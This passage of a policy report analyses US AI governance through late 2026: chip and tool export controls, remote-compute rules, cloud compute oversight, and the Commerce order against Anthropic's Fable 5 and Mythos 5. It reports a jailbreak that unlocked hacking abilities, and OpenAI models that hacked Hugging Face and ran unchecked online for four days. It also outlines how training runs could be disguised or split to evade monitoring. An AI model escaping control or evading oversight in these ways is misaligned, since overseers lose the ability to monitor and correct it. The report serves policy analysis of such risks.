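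Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new requirements, so there is no evidence of how well the tiers would have worked.

### The chip rules since May 2025

BIS said it would formally repeal and replace the Diffusion Rule, but it had issued no replacement by June 2026 (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The national caps were still in a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile, a trade reference site, checked in late August. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. The office can't make BIS enforce anything, so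 the decision mostly added to exporters' confusion.

The administration then loosened the rules on direct sales to China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, the agency reviews license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer Blackwell chips do not. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which the government had blocked nine months earlier.

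The exporter has to meet a long list of conditions:

- Its shipments of a given chip to China and Macau cannot exceed 50 percent of what it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales cannot delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized people from using the chips remotely.
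- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm the chips' specifications.

The cap still allows large exports. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China. Those chips would provide about half as much AI compute as Epoch AI estimates Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

The policy covers only chips exported from the United States. A Taiwan-made H200 shipped directly to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial, but the same chip can get a case-by-case review if it is first shipped to the United States for testing. Routing the chip this way also gives the U.S. government a chance to collect a share of the revenue.

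The requirement to screen customers is the most useful precedent for catastrophic-risk policy. It shows that BIS can make a license depend on how a foreign company will run its data center after the sale, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other countries. BIS could add a condition about testing dangerous models without creating a new kind of license. So far it has used license conditions to protect American supply and keep chips away from prohibited users.

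The rules for Chinese companies outside China remained strict but had become hard to follow. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement for foreign subsidiaries to another part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, some exporters asked whether that requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, said it did. The guidance added that "bona fide" data center operators did not have to stop using chips they already had, but it did not define "bona fide." Any subsidiary that had bought chips during the confusion could therefore hope to keep using them.

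### Chipmaking tools and the allies

Controls on finished chips would achieve less if China could make equally good ones. The October 2022 rules therefore also restricted the machines, parts and American expertise that Chinese factories need for advanced production. The United States acted alone at first, so American toolmakers lost sales while ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling many of their machines.

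American officials spent the following months persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt similar rules, and reached an understanding with both in January 2023. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of equipment that July. In September the Dutch government, which was already blocking EUV exports to China, began requiring them for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. Both countries still allow some sales and repairs that American companies cannot make.

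Washington has since offered exemptions to allies that match its controls. In September 2024, BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* created a license exception for countries with equivalent controls on certain chipmaking and quantum technologies. Three months later, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made chipmaking tools, but left out exports from the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries. The same package added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

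This is a plausible model for AI safety rules. If a government adopted an agreed standard, it could regulate its own companies and they would not need an American license, while companies elsewhere would. But the arrangement has gaps even in controls on China, about which the allies share some of Washington's concerns.

### The MATCH Act

Lawmakers from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to close those gaps by law. Its original text would have banned exports of deep ultraviolet lithography machines to all of China and placed restrictions on five named Chinese chip companies. Allies would have had 150 days to adopt matching controls before Washington expanded the foreign direct product rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

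As of December 8, 2026, the act was part of the annual defense bill but not yet law. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within days. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said in the article that negotiators had softened the act. In his reading, it would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that companies can now sell to China. He said the bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access.

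The Dutch government has been trying to stop it. According to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), trade minister Sjoerdsma was due in Washington to argue that the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export. Chinese customers accounted for about a fifth of ASML's net revenue. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has also said that allies should agree on such restrictions rather than have one country impose them.

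So far, presidents have been able to change nearly all the chip and tool controls themselves. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the act Congress's first major attempt to write such controls into law, and expects that they would then be almost impossible to change. That would make it harder for a president to trade them away for a commercial deal, or to relax them in return for a safety commitment from China. The 18-month ban on Blackwell chips would limit such bargaining only until it expires.

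### Whether BIS can do the job

BIS received about $235 million for 2026, up from $191 million the year before. In late 2025, Nvidia took in roughly as much as BIS's 2026 budget every nine hours. BIS has fewer than 600 employees to write the rules, process license applications and investigate violations. It handles around 40,000 applications a year, for products ranging from machine tools to encryption software. About a dozen of its officers are stationed abroad. In 2024, only one covered Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that includes some of the main routes for diverted chips.

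This is probably enough to review large sales by a handful of companies. BIS expects the January 2026 policy to bring only about 100 more applications a year. Checking what the applicants say is harder. BIS has promised to "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of each certification, which could mean finding out whether TSMC had capacity to spare or whether a Chinese data center screens its remote users. American officers need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit such a data center.

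BIS therefore depends heavily on exporters to police themselves, under rules that many of them find hard to understand. One company told the agency that only a small group of experts could follow the 2022 regulations. BIS disagreed but simplified some of the calculations. It also doesn't enforce all of its rules. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member has asked BIS to apply a Biden-era rule requiring chipmakers to check their customers.

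A larger budget would pay for more inspectors and better tracking of chips. Safety conditions would also require people who can judge whether a model is dangerous and whether its developer has tested it properly. BIS's technical staff specialize in the goods it controls, so the bureau would need help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

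## Control over rented computing power

Renting was a serious weakness in export controls written for shipped goods. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia or the United States, upload its program and data, and download the trained weights.

The gap came from BIS's reading of the law. In January 2009, long before anyone trained large AI models in the cloud, BIS advised that supplying computing capacity over a network was outside its regulations. It took the same position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein.

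### The November 2026 rule

BIS closed part of the gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. The published text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), attaches the license requirement to the chips and what their holder does with them. This is less direct than treating remote access as an export, which is how AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule.

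An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the operator will supply a "significant" volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. The same applies if a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. An operator that later takes on such a customer also needs a license, even if it had no part in the original sale.

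"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, the performance score BIS uses for chips, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The limit applies to a single data center, or to several that share work over a network as one system. With 760 H100s, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about ten years, so the rule covers customers far below the frontier. But a customer just under the limit could still train a model like V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have nearly the same computing power as H100s, so 760 H100s could repeat the run in about five months.

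The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. The table shows how the rule applies to some typical arrangements.

| Arrangement | License needed under the rule? |
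|---|---|
| A Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s in Japan to train a language model | Yes; BIS decides case by case |
| The same company rents 500 H100s there | No |
| It rents 5,000 H100s there to recommend products in an online shop | No |
| It rents 5,000 H100s in Texas | No, because the chips have not left the United States |
| A Malaysian company imports H100s for Malaysian customers | Yes |
| An American company imports H100s to Malaysia for the same customers | No, but the exporter must report the shipment |

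The third row reflects an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which BIS considers less of a threat to national security. Case-by-case review is also more lenient than the presumption of denial that a Chinese-owned company would usually face if it tried to buy chips for a data center in Japan.

Data centers that already had Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions," which in practice would mainly mean losing access to new chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements contestable, which suggests that operators may challenge them. BIS also threatened that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on their chip supply.

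The rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its license requirement for exporting model weights. An American lab may now need a license to rent chips to a large Chinese customer abroad, but the requirement that would have covered sending its best model there is gone.

BIS justifies the new controls partly by the danger that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. But a Brazilian or French company could still rent 50,000 chips without anyone asking whether it tests its models.

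### First effects on shipments and projects

A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to The Straits Times' account of the report, *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The rule allows such sales with a license, but one executive told the Financial Times that there was no guidance on how to apply, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026).

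According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, some data center operators that rent to Chinese companies are reportedly looking for buyers for their Nvidia chips, and lenders have frozen financing for such projects. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The figure comes from a single company that sells market data, and it combines cancelled projects with delays that BIS could end by granting licenses.

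These early reports show that the rule frightened suppliers and lenders, including some whose customers may have nothing to do with China, but not that Chinese companies have less compute. AIAIAI.FYI reports SemiAnalysis's view that Chinese labs may move training to China and run finished models overseas. That would leave foreign cloud providers with less information about the training runs that matter most for safety.

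### The Remote Access Security Act

A later administration could withdraw the November rule as easily as this one issued it. The Remote Access Security Act would add the power to control remote access to the 2018 export control law, so BIS would no longer have to rely on the shipment or transfer of a chip. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026. It was still not law on December 4, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among legislation "on the way." Chris McGuire reads the annual defense bill as also requiring licenses for remote access.

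Such a law could cover data centers inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. This gap is odd because American courts and inspectors have far more power over a building in Texas than over one in Malaysia. Because of this gap, a ban on large foreign rentals could push some Chinese customers toward American data centers, where the government could monitor them more easily.

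### Four jobs for cloud providers

A cloud provider keeps control of its chips, knows who pays to use them and can stop a customer's work, which makes it useful for safety policy whatever the customer's nationality. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that governments should regulate AI developers through cloud providers, which would act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

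As securers, providers protect the weights and code on their machines from hackers and their own employees. Providers already have strong commercial reasons to do this, but a regulator could require more protection for models whose theft would endanger the public.

Cloud providers acting as record keepers collect information about large compute users and pass it to the government. Without such reports, officials may learn about a training run only from the developer. A provider acting as a verifier would also check the developer's statements. If a company told a regulator it had used 10^25 FLOP but the provider's logs showed five times as much, the regulator would know to investigate.

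Enforcers refuse service to customers who break the rules, or cut those customers off during a run. This is the strongest of the four powers and the easiest to misuse, since a mistaken shutdown could waste weeks of a developer's work. A reasonable scheme would have a government agency make the decision and let the customer appeal.

Providers would also have conflicts of interest. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Each would be checking a major customer whose success it profits from. Google and Meta train models on their own chips, so no outside provider can check them. A law that applied only to rentals would miss some of the most capable developers.

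### What a provider can see

Heim and colleagues find that providers can usually work out how much compute a customer used and whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one. Most of the information comes from records that providers already keep for billing and maintenance.

A provider can estimate how much compute a customer uses fairly easily, without reading any of the customer's code or data. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, the chips could perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations at their full rated speed for 16-bit numbers, or about 10^25 at a more realistic 40 percent of that speed.

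The type of work is visible in how the chips behave. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips exchange results with each other every few seconds, and their power use stays high for weeks. A chatbot service uses many small groups of chips, each running its own copy of the model, and the load rises and falls as people wake up and go to bed.

Newer training methods make it harder to distinguish training a model from serving customers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers, much as it would for customers, and a program adjusts the model's weights according to how good the answers are. A developer could also disguise a training run by adding useless traffic or pausing work, though this would waste expensive chip time.

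The provider learns much less about what the model can do. Usage records don't show whether the training data included dangerous biology, whether the developer ran safety tests, or whether the model passed them. Inspecting the machines would help, but customers often encrypt their data, and Nvidia's recent chips can keep the provider from reading it even during processing. Some customers also rent whole machines and run all the software themselves.

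The November rule's exemption for recommender systems also depends on telling a recommender from a language model. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, builds both. If it rented 5,000 chips for its video recommendations and used them at night to train a chatbot, the provider might notice a change in the pattern of work but would have trouble proving what the new work was.

### Checking a customer

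Know-your-customer rules for cloud providers would resemble those for banks, which must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had finalized the proposal.

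Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks to rent 8,000 H100s in Malaysia from an American provider for 60 days. The provider first checks the company's registration, its owners and the source of its money. BIS already expects data centers to look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership. The order comes to about 126 million TPP, more than ten times the limit in the November rule, so the provider would need a license if the company's parent were in Shanghai.

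If the owners turn out to be investors in Dubai, the November rule allows the rental. Under a safety scheme, the provider would still estimate the size of the training run, about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent of full speed. That exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The provider would then ask what the customer planned to train, how the customer would test the model and who would have access to the weights.

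The provider would send the answers to a regulator, who could approve the run, ask for more information or require tests by CAISI. During the 60 days, the provider would compare the customer's plan with the number of chips in use and the pattern of work. It would also keep records after the run, so investigators could trace the developer if the model later caused harm.

Such a check could catch a front company or an undeclared training run, but not a well-known company that honestly described its plans and trained a dangerous model anyway. Cloud employees are not experts in biological weapons, so they would mostly check that someone else had done the safety tests. The scheme would therefore depend on the quality of those tests and the regulator's willingness to stop a run.

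### Privacy, evasion and lost business

Customers have good reasons to dislike such checks. The size and timing of a training run can reveal a company's plans, and the largest cloud providers sell AI models that compete with their customers' products. Foreign companies may be especially unwilling to give this information to the U.S. government. A high compute threshold would exempt most customers, since few businesses rent hundreds of advanced chips, and the regulator could forbid providers from using the reports commercially. But if dangerous models became cheaper to train, the regulator would have to lower the threshold and collect information about many more customers.

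A customer could also avoid the threshold by splitting its work between accounts or providers. Checks on ownership should catch some customers who open several accounts with one provider, but splitting a run between unrelated providers is harder to detect. Performing 10^26 operations in 100 days takes 29,000 H100s, which would have to be spread across at least 39 data centers to keep each one under the November limit.

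Ordinary training would work badly across that many sites, because the chips exchange too much data. In 2023, however, Google DeepMind researchers described a method called DiLoCo that cut this communication by a factor of 500 in tests on small models. Splitting a frontier run 39 ways would still be slow and difficult, but splitting a smaller one between three or four providers looks practical. Each provider would see only a modest customer. Only an agency that received reports from all of them could add up the total, and it would need reports on fairly small rentals, so better protection against splitting would mean less privacy.

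Rules that apply only to American providers, as the 2024 proposal did, carry a greater risk of losing business to foreign clouds. A customer who disliked the questions could rent Nvidia chips from a provider in another country. BIS can reduce this problem by attaching the same duties to chip licenses, because most foreign clouds also need American chips. The November rule does this for screening Chinese customers, and BIS could add safety checks for all other customers.

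The rule may even bring American cloud companies more business in Southeast Asia. Microsoft can receive chips in Malaysia without the license that a Malaysian competitor needs. The competitor may lose customers while it waits for a license, which gives it a reason to consider Huawei's chips. Any safety conditions attached to American chips would not apply to a data center that uses Huawei's.

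## Federal power over American AI companies

The U.S. government has more power over a frontier lab in San Francisco than over an American chip that has already left the country. If a law allows it, the government can order the lab to change or withdraw a model, and the order will affect users abroad within hours.

### Why a rule for a few companies reaches users everywhere

Labs usually keep the weights of their best models on servers they own or rent. When someone in Mumbai types a question, a server runs the model and sends back the answer, and the user never holds a copy of the weights. If the lab withdraws the model, nobody can keep using it.

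U.S. testing rules would spread abroad in much the same way. A lab sells one flagship model in most countries because training a separate one for each market would cost too much. If the U.S. government required a safeguard, the version sold in France would probably have it too.

Few companies would have to comply with federal orders on frontier AI. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead, with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also developing frontier models. But federal orders can't bind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, or recall weights that people have already downloaded.

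### The available powers

| Power | What the government can do | Can it stop a release? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | Require a license before foreigners get a model | Yes, if the lab can't separate foreign users from Americans | Using a model online may not count as an export |
| Procurement | Buy only from companies that accept its terms | No | A company can give up the business |
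| Defense Production Act | Collect information and put government orders first | Not directly | Congress wrote it to secure supplies |
| Voluntary testing | Examine a model before release | No | The developer can decline |
| Legislation | Require tests, reports or licenses | Yes | Congress has to agree on a bill |

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. President Biden's 2023 executive order used its information-gathering power to make developers report large training runs. In February 2026, Pentagon officials reportedly threatened to use the act to get Anthropic's models without the company's safety restrictions. Using the act to delay a dangerous model would stretch its purpose, which is to increase supply.

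CAISI does most of the voluntary testing outside the intelligence agencies. Its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements left out other frontier labs and did not provide for publishing the results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI can tell a company that its model is dangerous, but it cannot block the release.

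A mandatory license would almost certainly need a new law, because courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a question this large. Companies could also argue that some restrictions on models violate freedom of speech.

### The Pentagon dispute

The first big confrontation of 2026 was over procurement. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in February the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems.

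The courts split, partly because the government had used two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

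The Pentagon was trying to remove limits on how it could use AI, so the designation is hard to count as a measure against catastrophic risk. It may even have increased that risk by showing other labs that they can lose government business by restricting military use. The appeals court's reasoning is also awkward for safety policy. A lab that can change or switch off its model after delivery can fix a dangerous flaw, but the court treated a similar kind of influence as a reason for distrust.

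### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The White House began work on an executive order, but President Trump postponed the signing after companies complained about overregulation. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline would have given the government 90 days to assess a new model. The final version cut this to 30 days.

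On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order requires agencies to develop a classified test of models' abilities in cyberattack and defense. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to those partners. The public could wait longer than 30 days for access. The order states that this section does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for new models.

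Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that companies that decline to take part may still be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or trusted-partner status. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) raises the possibility that officials could use the review to win concessions from developers.

The order covers only part of catastrophic risk. It addresses cyberattacks, which could kill many people if they hit a power grid, but the classified test does not measure whether a model can help build a biological weapon or evade human control. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from safety, meaning giving AI systems human values, toward security against attacks. It also says the scheme could fail if a major developer declines to take part, the definition leaves out dangerous models, or the review is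 too short to find the problem.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more positive, arguing that a mandatory system would need a government test of when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. That is a fair point, since a license without a reliable test would be mostly paperwork. But outside researchers can't easily check a classified test.

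Less controversially, the order created a clearinghouse through which the government and companies find software flaws and distribute fixes. Fixing flaws in a hospital's network, for example, makes it harder to attack with any AI model, including Chinese models that U.S. orders cannot control. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury Department, which leads the work, had not specifically requested funding for it.

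### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government took a much less voluntary approach. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who used it to defend software.

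On June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license, effective immediately, to give either model to any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

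#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, the same tool that had stopped some of Nvidia's sales to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The 2018 export control law lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets the bureau require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

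The second ground is a poor fit for an order that also applied to Canadians and Germans. The department had a bigger problem because it is unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export.

Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But Fable's users see only its answers, never its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might argue that access could still amount to handing over the technology, because a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on huge numbers of its answers (distillation). The essay replies that engineers can also work backward from a finished computer program to its source code, yet BIS does not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

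In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) suggests the government could also argue that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. He finds the legal framework plausible on its face, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't stop such answers. The letter named the models but did not identify any particular kind of answer.

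In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the 2018 law's interagency and public notice process. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The department withdrew the order a week later, which removed much of the reason for a court to decide the question. BIS's November rule on rented computing power tied the license to the physical chips, which was legally safer.

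#### The two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In public, officials talked more about a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the administration's account that Amazon and five other companies found a way to unlock Fable's full hacking abilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

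Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a jailbreak this narrow, labs would have to stop releasing new models.

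Anthropic later tested the one case in which Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw. Every other model it tried could do the same, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is right, the order did little to keep the technique from foreign intelligence services, which could have used Kimi instead.

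#### How the order ended

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing the models, but gave no details. On June 30 he lifted the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

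Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company changed and promised. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also rejected harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment of the old safeguards makes it harder to see why the government needed to shut the models down.

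Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards meant to contain them. This lets government testers attack the safeguards before the public can. The company also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. These promises probably did more for safety than the shutdown itself, but they built on nearly two years of voluntary testing, so Anthropic might have made some of them anyway.

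The shutdown also hurt defensive work, because approved partners who used Mythos to find flaws in their own systems lost access to it for two weeks. Rozenshtein pointed out at the time that restricting foreign employees' access to the models could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair them.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI was more cautious two weeks later. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

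Adam Conner argues that these events created a licensing system without any law to support it. He has made this argument at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and in the legal publication Lawfare, where he calls the system "de facto" licensing in the title of *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026). In his view, no single step amounts to a license, but the executive order created a review, the action against Anthropic showed what could happen to a company that displeased the government, and OpenAI then waited for approval. He worries that a president could use the same power to favor a political ally or a company the president had invested in.

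Some on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes an involuntary licensing system in which nobody, including the administration, knows how to get a license. Officials made this worse by keeping the framework secret. They finished it by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and in mid-October Conner was still asking which models it covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

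Large companies had an advantage because some of them had previewed the AI review framework. Open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Startups that have not seen the framework must learn its rules before they can comply.

There is a reasonable case against calling this licensing. An analysis of the executive order in Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the order cites no statute that would support a permit system, and argues that courts would quickly block one. Mayer Brown reads the June letter narrowly, as a response to the hacking abilities of particular models rather than a claim of power over AI models in general. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks the action may have been a legitimate security response or a disproportionate one, but rejects the idea that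 Washington deliberately used a kill switch against Europe.

Conner's description fits how companies behaved that summer, although the critics are right about the law. A lab that skipped the review would break no published rule, but it could receive a letter the same afternoon and lose its foreign customers before a court heard the case. For models with strong hacking abilities, the review therefore works much like a license, but it lacks the features that would make a license useful for safety, such as published standards that apply to every lab and a way to appeal.

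Anthropic itself wants the government to have this kind of power. Two days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that failed, with protection against political favoritism. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government still lacks both a trusted process for evaluating models and proportionate remedies. A regulator with such remedies could have told Anthropic to fix the classifier within a week and left Fable running.

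### The September accord

Loss of control became a more urgent issue that summer, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and had operated unchecked on the internet for four days. In August, an article from Rep. Lieu's office, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), cited the incident in arguing for a legal power to shut down such systems.

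The White House chose another voluntary agreement. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, prevent the models from hacking other systems, and bring in outside auditors. At each company, a board committee would review the results.

A company that breaks its promises under the accord faces no penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Londono welcomes it as a step toward self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves important questions open (2026, *The Joint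 Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026) writes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies are to hire auditors by December 31, with deadlines for control standards and board reviews in January.

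The accord deals with loss of control more directly than the June executive order, but there are no audits to judge it by yet. An auditor hired by the company it inspects also has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same incentive, but the law sets standards for them and punishes fraud.

### The NSA's request on cryptography

In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptographic methods, which protect bank transfers, software updates and much else.

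The labs responded on December 5 with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* but did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

Keeping an attack secret while engineers replace the vulnerable system is normal security practice and could prevent serious harm. But the NSA also breaks codes to gather intelligence, so it has reasons for secrecy that are unrelated to public safety. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because researchers elsewhere may make the same discoveries. An agency that asked for a delay could partly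 answer her objection by setting a date to tell the people who have to fix the systems.

### Which federal actions reduced the danger

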